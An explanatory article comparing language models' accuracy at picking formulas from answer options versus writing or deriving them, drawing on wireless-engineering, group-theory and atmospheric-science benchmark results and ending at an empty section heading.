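# Choosing the right formula versus deriving it: multiple-choice and free-response accuracy in language models

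## Choosing a formula, writing it and deriving it

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text someone gives it. People use such models for physics, engineering and economics, where much of the work is getting a formula right. To test whether a model can do this, researchers can have it pick a formula from a list, write one for a situation they describe, or derive one from assumptions they state. Models have often done well with the list and much worse without it on the same material. The format gap is a model's accuracy with options minus its accuracy without them on the same questions.

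### A falling stone

Take the speed at which a stone hits the ground after someone drops it from a height h. If g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the air makes no difference, the answer is v = √(2gh). In a multiple-choice question the model would see a description of the drop and a fixed list:

- A. 2gh
- B. √(2gh)
- C. √(gh)
- D. √(2h/g)

Option B is the key, the correct option, and the other three are distractors. A model that answers B may have remembered the formula, derived it, or checked the units and guessed. A speed is in metres per second, which rules out A (square metres per second squared) and D (seconds) and leaves a guess between B and C. The grader receives the same letter in each case. The result also depends on the distractors. If all three had the units of a speed, checking units would not eliminate any of them.

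In free response, the model has no list of options and must answer from the question alone. Units still help, because the only way to combine g and h into a speed is √(gh) multiplied by some number. The list offered two candidates for that number. Without it the possibilities are unlimited, and the model must either remember the 2 under the root or work it out. When the model has to write a whole hidden equation from a description of the system the equation describes, the task is called full equation completion, which the wireless engineering tests in the next section use. A correct free-response answer shows that the model can produce the formula without seeing options, but not that it could explain why the formula holds, since √(2gh) appears in many school textbooks and memory alone would be enough.

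A derivation is a chain of justified steps from stated assumptions to a formula. Here the assumptions are that the stone starts from rest, g stays constant during the fall, and there is no air resistance. Under these assumptions, the stone's speed after a time t is gt and the distance it has fallen is gt²/2. Setting that distance equal to h gives the duration of the fall, t = √(2h/g). Anyone who stops here, one step early, will get option D. Multiplying by g gives the speed, v = g√(2h/g) = √(2gh).

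A correct derivation shows that the formula follows from the assumptions and lets a reader check each step. The same reasoning often works for similar problems. If someone throws the stone downward at speed u, it gives √(u² + 2gh), which can't be read off the original formula. However, a model can memorise famous derivations as well as famous formulas, so a problem with a changed assumption is a better test than the textbook case. A derivation with a wrong step can also end in the right formula, so a grader who marks only the last line is testing whether the model can write the formula, even if the prompt asked for a derivation.

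### Why tests of models use lists

Multiple choice is used mostly because it makes grading easier. The stone's speed can be correctly written as √(2gh), (2gh) to the power one half, g√(2h/g), or a sentence in words, and whoever grades free responses has to accept all of these and reject √(gh). In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe grading a free response as deciding whether it belongs to the question's set of correct answers. For mathematical expressions, software that checks equivalence can often decide this. Answers in ordinary language can be paraphrased in so many ways that listing the whole set is impractical. Multiple choice reduces the set to one member, so a script can grade thousands of answers by comparing letters. Frederick Kelly introduced the format in 1916 as an alternative to grading essays,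 also for the sake of speed and objectivity.

Chandak and colleagues object that multiple choice changes the task. A model that sees the key and the distractors only has to tell them apart, instead of generating a correct answer from the question alone. Their example is a question from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning with up to ten options per question. DeepSeek v3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, picked the key from the list but gave a wrong answer when it saw only the question.

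Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, trace the use of multiple-choice questions in machine testing to MCTest, a 2013 collection of 660 children's stories with four-option questions. Later collections were larger and broader, such as MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, which has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. In 2024, three of the four datasets in OpenAI's post about its o1-preview model were multiple-choice, as were 66% of the tasks in Meta's announcement of Llama 3.1. Users seldom supply answer options themselves. In a collection of real conversations that Raman and colleagues cite, queries in the style of multiple choice made up 7.2% of the tasks.

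OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Testers can make an ordinary model reply immediately with a single letter, but a reasoning model writes first, so if it is given a list of options, it can try them one by one and discard some. With the stone, it could notice that D gets smaller as g gets larger, which would mean that stones land more gently on heavier planets. This is sensible reasoning that a person might also use in an exam, but it is only possible when the options are given.

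### How much guessing adds

Some correct picks are luck, and testers have long had a standard allowance for it. The allowance rests on the know-or-guess model ("model" here in the statistician's sense, a set of simplifying assumptions): a test-taker either can produce the answer or picks an option at random. Suppose the test-taker can produce the answer with probability F, and there are k options. With probability F the pick is right. With probability 1 − F it is a blind guess, which succeeds one time in k. The expected score p is then

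p = F + (1 − F)/k

Collecting the terms in F gives p = 1/k + F(1 − 1/k). Subtract 1/k from both sides, divide by 1 − 1/k, and the result is the chance correction:

F = (p − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

It puts a blind guesser at 0 and a perfect score at 1.

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 four-option questions right. The correction gives (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60. Under its assumptions, the model could produce 60 of the answers and guessed at the other 40, getting 10 right and 30 wrong. Educational testers usually write the correction in counts. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988) gives teachers a version that subtracts the number wrong, divided by k − 1, from the number right. Here that gives 70 − 30/3 = 60. The two versions agree whenever the test-taker leaves nothing blank.

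The same assumptions predict a format gap. If F is the free-response accuracy, the gap is p − F = (1 − F)/k, which shrinks as F rises. On four-option questions, the expected gap from blind guessing is at most 25 percentage points, when F is zero, and falls to 10 points for a model that writes 60% of the answers correctly. A gap much larger than the formula predicts needs another explanation.

Raman and colleagues measure this by calculating the multiple-choice score a model would get if it guessed blindly whenever it couldn't write the correct answer, then subtracting that from its actual score. With four options, the calculated score is 0.75 times the free-response accuracy, plus 0.25. If a model writes 50% of the answers correctly and picks 80% correctly, the format gap is 30 points. Guessing accounts for 12.5 of those, and Raman and colleagues call the remaining 17.5 "exploitation". That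 name is loaded, because although some of the remainder may come from quirks in the options that have nothing to do with the subject, some may come from real but partial knowledge of physics, such as knowing that a speed can't have the units of time.

The main problem with the know-or-guess model is that it ignores partial knowledge. Testing specialists have criticised it for decades, and Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called its assumption "usually totally implausible". A test-taker who knows only units will be right half the time on questions like the one about the stone. The chance correction turns 50% into (0.50 − 0.25)/0.75, or one third, even though this person can't write any of the formulas. False beliefs have the opposite effect. Someone convinced that the answer is √(gh) will choose C every time and do worse than a blind guesser. An earlier review from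 the Educational Testing Service, *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, describes other weaknesses, including test-takers' habits of favouring certain positions in the list.

Frary warns against reading a corrected score as an estimate of what the same person would get on a fill-in-the-blank test. If a teacher dictates 100 words chosen at random from a list of 1,000 and a pupil spells 85 correctly, it is reasonable to estimate that the pupil can spell about 850 of the whole list. If the test were multiple choice, scores would tend to be higher, even after the correction, because people can recognise answers that they can't produce. No theory predicts how much higher, so someone has to run both tests and compare the results. The same is true for language models, where the correction provides a baseline, the score to expect if the answer options helped only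 through blind luck.

### Recognition and recall

Frary's pupil, who can pick out a spelling but can't produce it, illustrates a distinction psychologists draw between recall, which is producing an item from memory, and recognition, which is judging whether one has met a presented item before. People usually score higher on recognition. Generation-recognition theory, an influential account, explains this by dividing recall into two steps, generating candidates and then recognising the right one, whereas recognition needs only the second step. In its simple form, the theory implies that people can recognise anything they can recall. The know-or-guess model similarly assumes that anyone who can produce an answer will also pick it from a list.

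In 1973 Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson showed that people can recall words that they fail to recognise. *Encoding specificity revisited* (2012) describes their procedure. People studied pairs such as whisky–WATER, with instructions to learn the word in capitals. Later they saw a different cue, such as lake, wrote down six words that it brought to mind, and circled any that they recognised from the study list. They recognised 24% of the studied words that they had written down. When they then saw the original cues, such as whisky, they recalled 63% of the words. Tulving and Thomson proposed that a cue works only if it matches what the person stored, and these people had stored water as something to drink. The effect extends to general knowledge. Muter (1978), in *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, had 54 people mark the famous surnames in a list and then fill in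 the same surnames from descriptions. They had failed to recognise 53.4% of the names that they went on to recall. The cue "author of *The Last of the Mohicans*, James Fenimore" identifies one person, whereas "Cooper" alone could refer to many. Muter (1984), in *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning*, measured the effect at only 1.4% for names such as Kierkegaard, which have a single famous bearer and hardly any others. So people who can recall a word may not recognise it, and vice versa, and which ability gives the higher score depends a good deal on the cues.

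The parallel between these memory experiments and formulas is loose. A model facing four options has to judge which one is correct, which is a different task from recognizing one it has seen before. But a list of options and the wording of a description are both cues, and either can be the more helpful one. Raman and colleagues, who study inflated scores, acknowledge evidence that multiple choice sometimes lowers a model's score. The memory experiments also have no counterpart to derivation. A student who has forgotten √(2gh), and wouldn't confidently pick it out of a list, can still derive it from constant acceleration in three lines.

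## The wireless engineering tests: from multiple choice to the full equation

A model can write √(2gh) from memory, but many equations in wireless communication papers are harder to remember because they describe one arrangement of antennas and receivers, chosen for that study. *WirelessMathBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 587 questions based on 40 such papers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answered 76% of the multiple-choice questions correctly but wrote only 7.83% of the full equations correctly. Four months later, a team with many of the same members published a larger test in the same field, on which DeepSeek-R1 scored 65.41% on multiple choice and 43.98% on full equations. The gap between the two formats was 68 points on the first test and 21 on the second, and most of that change seems to come from the questions, not from progress in the models.

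### How WirelessMathBench hides an equation

The simplest equation in the field is y = hx + n, where x is the signal a transmitter sends and y is what the receiver gets. The path through the air weakens and delays the signal, which engineers express as multiplication by a complex number h. The term n is added noise. With several antennas at each end, x, y and n become vectors and h becomes a matrix. The order of the factors then matters, and so does whether a matrix is transposed, with its rows and columns swapped.

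In the multiple-choice questions of WirelessMathBench, the model has to select the correct expression from a list with closely related distractors. The fill-in questions show an equation with parts masked. Level 1 hides as little as a single variable, and Levels 2 and 3 hide progressively more. For full equation completion, the model gets only a short description of the system, such as a base station that reaches a user through a relay. Li and colleagues say the solver has to derive the expression "from first principles", at the level they would expect of a human expert. They published scores only for models, not for human experts.

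Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was also one of the sixteen models tested, judge whether each written answer was equivalent to the reference. Each model answered each question once, with no worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4o judged the final expression, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this could miss faulty reasoning in the earlier steps. So in practice they tested whether a model can write the formula, even if they expected the model to derive it.

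### The scores

These are the results for seven of the sixteen models, in percent:

| Model | Multiple choice | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Full equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.00 | 60.00 | 33.91 | 12.50 | 7.83 |
| OpenAI o1 | 66.40 | 59.17 | 32.17 | 8.04 | 6.96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.40 | 50.00 | 24.35 | 6.25 | 6.96 |
| GPT-4o | 72.80 | 42.50 | 28.70 | 6.25 | 4.35 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 70.40 | 37.50 | 26.09 | 7.14 | 6.09 |
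| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 65.60 | 38.33 | 17.39 | 2.68 | 6.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.40 | 20.00 | 4.35 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

For DeepSeek-R1 at Level 2, the published table gives 34.91%, but the text gives 33.91%. The text must be right, since only 33.91% is consistent with the 38.05% average that Li and colleagues report for the model.

Working backwards from the percentages gives 125 multiple-choice questions, then 120, 115 and 112 at the three fill-in levels, and 115 full equations, for a total of 587. DeepSeek-R1's 7.83% is therefore 9 equations out of 115, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 14%. DeepSeek-V3 and o1 each got 8 right, GPT-4o got 5, and Mistral 7B got 1. Differences of one or two equations from a single run are too small to rank the leading models. But the fall from 76% is far too large to be noise, and every model tested shows a similar one.

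Most of the drop in accuracy happens before the equation is completely hidden. DeepSeek-R1's score drops 16 points from multiple choice to Level 1, another 26 by Level 2, and 21 more by Level 3. It drops less than 5 points from Level 3 to the full equation, which is within the noise. Four of the sixteen models did slightly better on full equations than at Level 3. Perhaps too little of the equation remains visible at Level 3 to help, or perhaps scores this close to zero can't fall much further.

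DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, so comparing the two helps show the effect of training R1 to reason at length. That training seems to have helped where part of the equation was visible, by about 10 points at Levels 1 and 2. On full equations the two models are one question apart, and V3 did slightly better on multiple choice. If long derivations were the main obstacle, one would expect the reasoning model to have the clearest lead when it has to write the whole equation. The lack of a lead there isn't conclusive, because a task that's too hard for both models would also produce two scores near zero. But it may also mean that the models lacked information that reasoning couldn't supply, such as which symbols a paper used.

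Extra training on telecommunications text didn't help either. A version of LLaMA-3-8B with this training got 1 full equation right, compared with 3 for the original, and scored about 5 points lower on multiple choice. Li and colleagues suspect that the extra text was mostly about protocols, the rules devices use to exchange messages, and contained little of the mathematics in the test.

### What DeepSeek-R1 got wrong

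To see how answers failed, Li and colleagues took a random sample of 40 wrong answers by DeepSeek-R1, from the fill-in questions and the full equations together, and sorted them by type:

- In 31%, the model filled one blank correctly and got another in the same equation wrong, or ran two blanks together.
- In 29%, it used the wrong symbol or left one out.
- In 24%, the derivation went wrong, for example because the model confused the power of a pilot signal (a known signal that the receiver uses to measure the channel) with the power of the user's transmission, and carried the mistake through to the end.
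- In 11%, it brought in terms from a different kind of system.
- The remaining 4% were a mixture, including answers that broke off halfway.

These shares don't correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 40. They do match counts of 14, 13, 11, 5 and 2 out of 45, so some answers may have received more than one label. The sample is also small and doesn't separate the full equations from the fill-in questions. The largest category can hardly occur when a single blank covers the whole equation. Among the remaining errors, wrong or missing symbols outnumber faulty derivations 13 to 11, which is too close to say which problem is bigger.

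In Li and colleagues' example of a wrong symbol, the answer has H_BR where the reference has its conjugate transpose (the matrix with its rows and columns swapped and the sign of every imaginary part reversed). Whether this is a serious mistake depends on what the model was told. If the description gives the matrix's dimensions, only one version may fit the rest of the equation, and the model should have used it. If the description doesn't give them, a competent engineer who hasn't read the paper might well write the version marked wrong, because the same channel can appear as H in one paper and as its conjugate transpose in another.

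### Derivation or notation?

Some equations in this field take knowledge to write but hardly any derivation. An example is the phase-shift matrix of a reconfigurable intelligent surface, which is a panel of small elements that reflect radio waves, each with an adjustable delay. Such surfaces are among the topics that Li and colleagues cover. Engineers usually write the matrix as

Φ = diag(e^(jθ₁), …, e^(jθ_N))

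Here θ₁ to θ_N are the phase shifts of the N elements, j is the imaginary unit, and "diag" means a matrix with the listed values on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. If a question described the surface and asked for this matrix, the answer would restate the description in symbols. To write it, a solver has to know that multiplying a signal by e^(jθ) shifts its phase by θ, and that a diagonal matrix means each element acts separately. This takes knowledge of the field, but no chain of steps like setting gt²/2 equal to h and solving for t.

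The translation also depends on choices that someone else has made. A real surface absorbs part of the wave, so a careful engineer might put a factor smaller than 1 in front of each exponential. Many papers assume a perfect reflector and leave the factor out. Each equation is correct under its own assumption, but a grader with one reference answer will accept only one of them, so the description has to say which assumption applies. The stone problem had the same difficulty, since someone who allowed for air resistance would get a different speed, but its assumptions fit in one sentence. A model of a wireless system can involve a dozen such choices, and if the description omits even one, a good answer can be marked wrong.

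Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Rethinking Wireless Communications through Formal Mathematical AI Reasoning*. Their review of benchmarks for mathematical reasoning classes WirelessMathBench as a test of mathematical modelling rather than multi-step derivation. They also gave five language models five problems that are closer to real derivation. The problems concern Cramér–Rao bounds, which limit how precisely a measurement can determine quantities such as the distance and angle of an object. Each problem gives a signal model. The solver has to differentiate it, assemble the derivatives into a matrix, invert the matrix and simplify the result. The language models planned the steps and a computer algebra program carried them out.

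Most of the failures were algebraic. Errors in sums or closed forms made up 29.4%, incomplete derivations 23.5%, and wrong constants or signs another 23.5%. Mismatches with the intended system model made up 11.8%. There were only 17 failures, but few of them came from choosing a different starting point when the problem had fixed one. In WirelessMathBench, DeepSeek-R1 failed 106 equations, probably many because it couldn't derive them and many because it couldn't guess what the authors had in mind, but it's hard to tell how many of each.

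### The successor defines its symbols

The September 2025 successor largely removes one of these difficulties. *WirelessMathLM* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced WirelessMathBench-XL, which has 4,027 questions from 970 papers. The team mainly wanted to train small models by reinforcement learning, which required far more questions than the original 587, so they produced most of them automatically. They began with 47,000 papers, used a GPT-4-based filter to find those with substantial mathematics, and had DeepSeek-R1 extract the equations and write questions about them. After GPT-4o screened the questions, four PhD students and two postdoctoral researchers reviewed the rest, with at least two reviewers per question, and accepted about 78%.

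The instructions for writing the questions required a definition of every symbol in the equation, including the dimensions of each vector and matrix, and units where they apply. Li and colleagues set aside 800 questions as a test. Of these, 133 are multiple-choice with four options, 476 are fill-in questions that hide 25%, 50% or 75% of an equation, and 191 ask for the full equation.

The definitions in a question can make the full equation much easier to write. One question about a received signal defines vectors for the wanted signal, the interference and the noise, a transmit power for the first two, and matrices for what the channel does to them. The model has to write the complete equation "including all three components". Anyone who multiplies each vector by its matrix, scales the first two by the square root of their power and adds everything up should get it right. The square root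 is the only step that requires any physics (power grows with the square of a signal's amplitude). The reviewers gave this question 5 out of 5.

Another of their top-rated examples, about a vehicle's fuel consumption, has an error that the falling stone makes easy to spot. The reference answer adds up the forces on the vehicle, multiplies by the speed, allows for transmission losses and accessory power, and divides by the engine's efficiency. The result is a power in watts, but the question defines the fuel rate in kilograms per second. Getting that rate also requires dividing by the energy in a kilogram of fuel, and the question has no symbol for it. A model that checked its units would either get stuck or write something that doesn't match the reference.

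The multiple-choice questions have their own shortcuts. In one, the model must identify the matrix of pilot signals that an access point receives. The four options differ only in which vector they transpose and whether they also take the complex conjugate. The question gives all the dimensions, and they don't fit in two of the options, so a solver can discard those without knowing what a pilot signal is. As with the stone, this check leaves two options, here the transpose and the conjugate transpose of the pilot sequence. The transpose is marked correct and is the more literal reading of the description, but some papers in this field define their pilots the other way round, so the right choice depends a good deal on notation.

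### Comparing the two tests

Five models appear under the same names in both sets of results. The table gives their percentage scores on multiple choice and on full equations. The "Predicted" columns show the multiple-choice score that the know-or-guess model predicts from the full-equation score, assuming four options per question. Neither paper makes this calculation.

| Model | First test: full equation | Predicted choice | Actual choice | XL: full equation | Predicted choice | Actual choice |
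|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.83 | 31 | 76.00 | 43.98 | 58 | 65.41 |
| GPT-4o | 4.35 | 28 | 72.80 | 24.61 | 43 | 54.14 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 6.09 | 30 | 65.60 | 28.27 | 46 | 54.14 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 6.09 | 30 | 70.40 | 33.51 | 50 | 60.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.74 | 26 | 58.40 | 24.61 | 43 | 42.11 |

All five models scored 20 to 36 points higher on full equations in the second test, but 10 to 19 points lower on multiple choice. If the only change had been better models, both scores should have risen, so the full equations became easier and the multiple-choice questions became harder.

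In the first test, blind guessing explains little of the difference between the two formats. DeepSeek-R1 was predicted to score 31% on multiple choice but scored 76%. In the second test, it was predicted to score 58% and scored 65.41%. With 133 questions, a score of 65% has a margin of error of about 8 points in either direction, so for this one model the remaining difference could be chance. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model when the second test came out, wrote 41.36% of the full equations, which gives a prediction of 56%, and scored 63.91% on multiple choice. All nine commercial models in the second test beat their predictions, by 3 to 15 points, which makes pure chance less likely. But they all answered the same questions, so a quirk in those questions would affect all nine.

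It would be convenient to conclude that defining the symbols closed most of the gap. It may well have, but several other things changed at the same time:

- The questions come from 970 papers instead of 40, and the range of subjects is much wider. Deep learning is the most common technique in the source papers.
- DeepSeek-R1 wrote the questions in the second test. This might have given it an advantage when it came to answer them, though DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well on the full equations.
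- Many of the new questions name the parts that the answer should contain.
- In the first test GPT-4o graded all the written answers. In the second, software compares them with the reference first, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini decides only when a simple comparison fails.

An experiment that only added definitions to the original 115 full equations would separate the effect of the first cause from the rest, but nobody appears to have published one.

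Both tests have a more basic problem. A format gap is a difference on the same questions, but in both tests the multiple-choice and full-equation questions deal with different equations, and often with different amounts of an equation. The result therefore depends heavily on which written score one compares with multiple choice. In the first test, DeepSeek-R1 filled in 60% of the Level 1 blanks. If that is a fair measure of what it can produce, the know-or-guess model predicts 70% on multiple choice, and the unexplained part shrinks from 45 points to 6. In the second test, GPT-5 got 63.20% of the fill-in questions right, almost the same as its 63.91% on multiple choice. Blind guessing on the questions it couldn't answer should have raised its multiple-choice score to 72%, so by this measure the options seem to have lowered its score.

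Neither comparison is obviously the right one. A multiple-choice question about a whole right-hand side covers about as much as full equation completion, but if the distractors differ from the correct answer in a single symbol, choosing between them is more like filling in one blank. DeepSeek-R1's scores of 76% on multiple choice and 7.83% on full equation completion are both sound measurements, but the 68-point gap between them combines the effects of the options, the longer answer, and the missing information about notation, in unknown proportions.

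### A very small model that matches GPT-4o

The smallest model in the second test, Qwen2.5-0.5B, has half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1. Before any training on wireless questions, the small model scored 27.07% on multiple choice, barely above the 25% expected from blind guessing. On the fill-in questions it scored 5.25%, against 43.62% for GPT-4o. But on full equations it nearly matched GPT-4o, answering 46 of 191 questions correctly (24.08%) to GPT-4o's 47 (24.61%).

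This is very odd, because a model that can rarely complete a partly shown equation shouldn't be able to write nearly a quarter of them from scratch. Size doesn't explain the pattern either, since the untrained 3-billion-parameter version, six times as large, got 15.71%, and the 7-billion-parameter one got 25.13%. Li and colleagues report these scores without commenting on the anomaly.

The descriptions are one likely cause, because when a description lists every part of the equation in a sensible order, a model can get partway to the answer by copying the symbols and putting plus signs between them. The answer format, rather than the mathematics, may also make the fill-in questions harder for small models. Many have several blanks, and the model has to return the answers separately and in the right order. One mistake loses all the credit, while a full equation needs only one answer.

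The grader, GPT-4.1-mini, may also have been too generous. It had to compare long expressions, and a small model can easily produce one that looks like the reference but isn't equivalent to it. Li and colleagues missed such a difference themselves. They present one answer from their trained 7-billion-parameter model as an example of a high-quality solution, although it omits the transmit power and a square root that are in the reference. They don't say how GPT-4.1-mini marked it.

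A rerun suggests that small models' full-equation scores are unstable. Sun (2026), in *SignalReasoner*, tested the untrained 3-billion-parameter model on the same 800 questions. It answered 99 correctly, the same total as in 2025, but only 18 of those were full equations, down from 30. Sun doesn't discuss the discrepancy, which could come from the prompt, the answer-length limit, the grading or chance.

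GPT-4o may be able to do more than copy symbols, since its 47 equations may be quite different from the small model's 46. But a score of about 24% on these questions isn't evidence of much ability. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and GPT-4o all score between 22% and 25% on full equations, although their fill-in scores range from 15% to 44%. DeepSeek-R1's 43.98% is clearly higher, so it was doing something that the smallest model couldn't. But the rise from 7.83% to 43.98% overstates how much more of the real work it did if about a fifth of the new equations could be copied.

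### No scores for newer models

All the scores for large models on these two tests date from 2025. Sun's paper includes a table with GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and others, but it repeats the 2025 figures, and Sun ran and trained only the model with 3 billion parameters. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published results on either test for a leading model released in 2026. DeepSeek-R1's scores of 7.83% and 43.98% are therefore a poor guide to how current models would do on the same questions.

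Researchers in the field have partly moved on to other tests. *WirelessBench* (2026) criticises both collections for treating each formula in isolation and marking it right or wrong, and offers tasks in which a model has to use outside tools and can get credit for an answer within a tolerance. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, runs a leaderboard for telecommunications models. *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026) lists its seven tests, which include neither WirelessMathBench nor its successor. The nearest equivalent is TeleMath, a set of mathematical problems from wireless engineering. In the *TelecomGPT-R1* evaluation, software marks the TeleMath answers by comparing numbers and allowing for differences in units. This avoids most arguments about notation, but a model can get the right number without writing down the general formula.

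## What happens when the same questions lose their options

In both wireless tests, the questions with options dealt with different equations from the questions without them, so nobody can tell how much of the accuracy gap came from the options. To measure that, an experimenter has to give a model the same question twice, once with the options and once without, so that the question's difficulty mostly cancels out.

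Pairing the answers also reveals more than two percentages would. Suppose a model answers N questions both ways. It gets b of them right only with the options and c of them right only without. The format gap is then

(b − c)/N

The gap between multiple-choice and free-response accuracy depends only on the questions that the model gets right in one format and wrong in the other. If the model gets 20 out of 100 questions right only with the options (b) and 5 right only without them (c), the gap is 15 points. A gap of zero could mean that the options made no difference, or that they helped and harmed equally often.

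Deleting the answer options changes several things at once. The model can no longer guess from them, check a result against them, or use them to work out what the question is asking. "How fast does the stone land?" makes sense without options, but "Which of these statements about the stone is true?" doesn't, because it has countless correct answers. The grader also has to judge whether an answer is right instead of comparing letters. A fair experiment therefore needs questions that stand on their own and a grader that accepts every equivalent form of the correct answer.

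### Formulas

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, ran this experiment on questions whose answers are formulas. They took the mathematics and engineering parts of SuperGPQA, a large collection of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and kept those whose answer is an equation, inequality, interval, set, matrix or piecewise function. They discarded questions that lacked necessary context, first with a language model's help and then by hand. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, judged whether each written answer, including its own, was equivalent to the reference.

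When the options are removed from SuperGPQA questions, o3's accuracy falls from 69.10% to 57.19%, a drop of 11.9 points, and that of Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, falls from 69.33% to 53.74%, a drop of 15.6 points. The lower scores come from the paper's full results, which list the SuperGPQA questions separately. The text of the paper instead gives 62.90% for o3 and 55.58% for Qwen3-235B, which would make the drops 6.2 and 13.8 points. Those scores aren't comparable with the multiple-choice ones because they are averages over all of PrincipiaBench, a benchmark that the team assembled from SuperGPQA and three other sources. The larger drops also fit the paper's statement that removing the options lowers scores by 10 to 20 points, which a drop of 6.2 would contradict.

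Guessing accounts for only a small part of these drops. Assuming ten options per question, correcting for chance lowers o3's multiple-choice score to 65.7%, still 8.5 points above its free-response score. The same correction leaves a gap of 12.2 points for Qwen3-235B. Guessing accounts for the entire drop in a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 16.18% with options and 7.40% without. The correction lowers its multiple-choice score to 6.9%, slightly below its free-response score.

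The Qwen3 models also let users switch long reasoning on or off. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B's corrected gap is 5.8 points, less than half its gap with reasoning. Two smaller Qwen3 models show the same pattern. Reasoning improves the models' free-response accuracy, but it improves their multiple-choice accuracy more, perhaps because a model that reasons with the options in view has more chance to use them.

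### A question about a group

Aggarwal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question from group theory. A finite group G is a finite set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a square. A two-dimensional representation f assigns a 2 × 2 matrix to each operation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. In this question, every matrix has 1 as an eigenvalue, so it leaves some nonzero vector unchanged. χ(x) is the sum of the two eigenvalues of the matrix for x. The solver has to find ⟨1_G, χ⟩, the average of χ over the group, which equals the number of independent vectors that all the matrices leave unchanged.

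The expected answer is

(1/|G|)(2 + Σ Re χ(x))

where |G| is the number of operations, Re means the real part, and the sum runs over every operation except the one that does nothing. When Qwen3-235B saw ten options, it worked backwards from them and chose correctly. When it saw only the question, it answered 1. Aggarwal and colleagues object that the value can also be 2, and that the model assumed without justification that all the matrices share an unchanged vector.

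The model should have proved that assumption, which is true and has a short proof. If d(x) is the second eigenvalue of the matrix for x, then χ(x) = 1 + d(x). Since the first eigenvalue is 1, d(x) is also the determinant of the matrix. Determinants multiply when matrices do, so the average of d over the group is 1 if every d(x) is 1, and 0 otherwise. The average of χ is therefore either 2 or 1, so there is always at least one shared vector. The average is 2 only if both eigenvalues of every matrix are 1. In a finite group, every matrix must then be the identity, which leaves all vectors unchanged.

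So Qwen3-235B's answer was right except in one trivial case. The expected answer doesn't use the condition about eigenvalues. It only restates the definition of the average, with the 2 for the do-nothing operation written separately, and it holds for any two-dimensional representation. The answer "1, or 2 if every matrix is the identity" would solve more of the problem than the key does, but a judge might still mark it wrong. The options here mainly supplied the expected form of the answer, so this case doesn't show that the model couldn't derive it.

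### Calculations in atmospheric science

Numerical answers avoid some of this trouble, because a grader can compare two numbers without worrying about their form. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 670 four-option questions from AtmosSci-Bench, an existing test built from 67 problem templates with ten sets of numbers each. A model returned a letter when it had the options, and when it didn't, it wrote a short computer program, which the researchers ran to compare its output with the key. To write the program, a model has to find the right formula itself and apply it.

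The table gives the percentage correct. For the last column, Ran and colleagues apply the chance correction to the multiple-choice score and subtract the score at 20% tolerance.

| Model | With options | Computed, within 5% | Computed, within 20% | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (reasoning) | 94.5 | 60.0 | 61.9 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 88.5 | 53.0 | 55.7 | 29.0 |
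| GPT-5.5 (no reasoning) | 80.1 | 49.6 | 53.0 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (no reasoning) | 88.1 | 43.3 | 45.8 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3 | 27.2 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.0 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 20.8 |

Ran and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash in both formats. For the other three models, they took the multiple-choice scores from the AtmosSci-Bench paper.

Strict marking doesn't explain the gap, since accepting answers within 20% of the key instead of 5% raises the computed scores by only 2 to 3 points. Having to write a program also seems to matter little for strong models. On another set of problems, six model configurations answered in both code and prose, and their two scores differed by at most about 3 points.

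Faulty answer keys mattered a great deal. To find them, Ran and colleagues had two models review the questions for flaws and two models solve them without seeing the key. GPT-5.4 did both. The researchers judged a template faulty only if both reviewers flagged it and the two solvers either agreed on an answer that contradicted the key or disagreed with each other. After checking by hand, they judged 19 of the 67 templates faulty, or 190 of the 670 questions.

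On the remaining 480 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro computed 78.3% correctly, up from 60.0% on the full set, while its multiple-choice score rose only from 94.5% to 96.5%. These scores imply that on the 190 questions removed as faulty, it computed the keyed answer about 14% of the time but picked the keyed option about 89% of the time. A wrong key can still be the option closest to the correct result, so a model that calculates correctly may fail the question in free response and pass it in multiple choice.

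After this clean-up, the corrected gap is 12.1 points for GPT-5.5, 15.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 26.7 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The audit may have removed some sound but difficult questions, since it counted disagreement between the solvers as a warning sign. Removing those questions would make the gaps slightly too small, while any faulty keys the audit missed would make them too large.

### The nearest option

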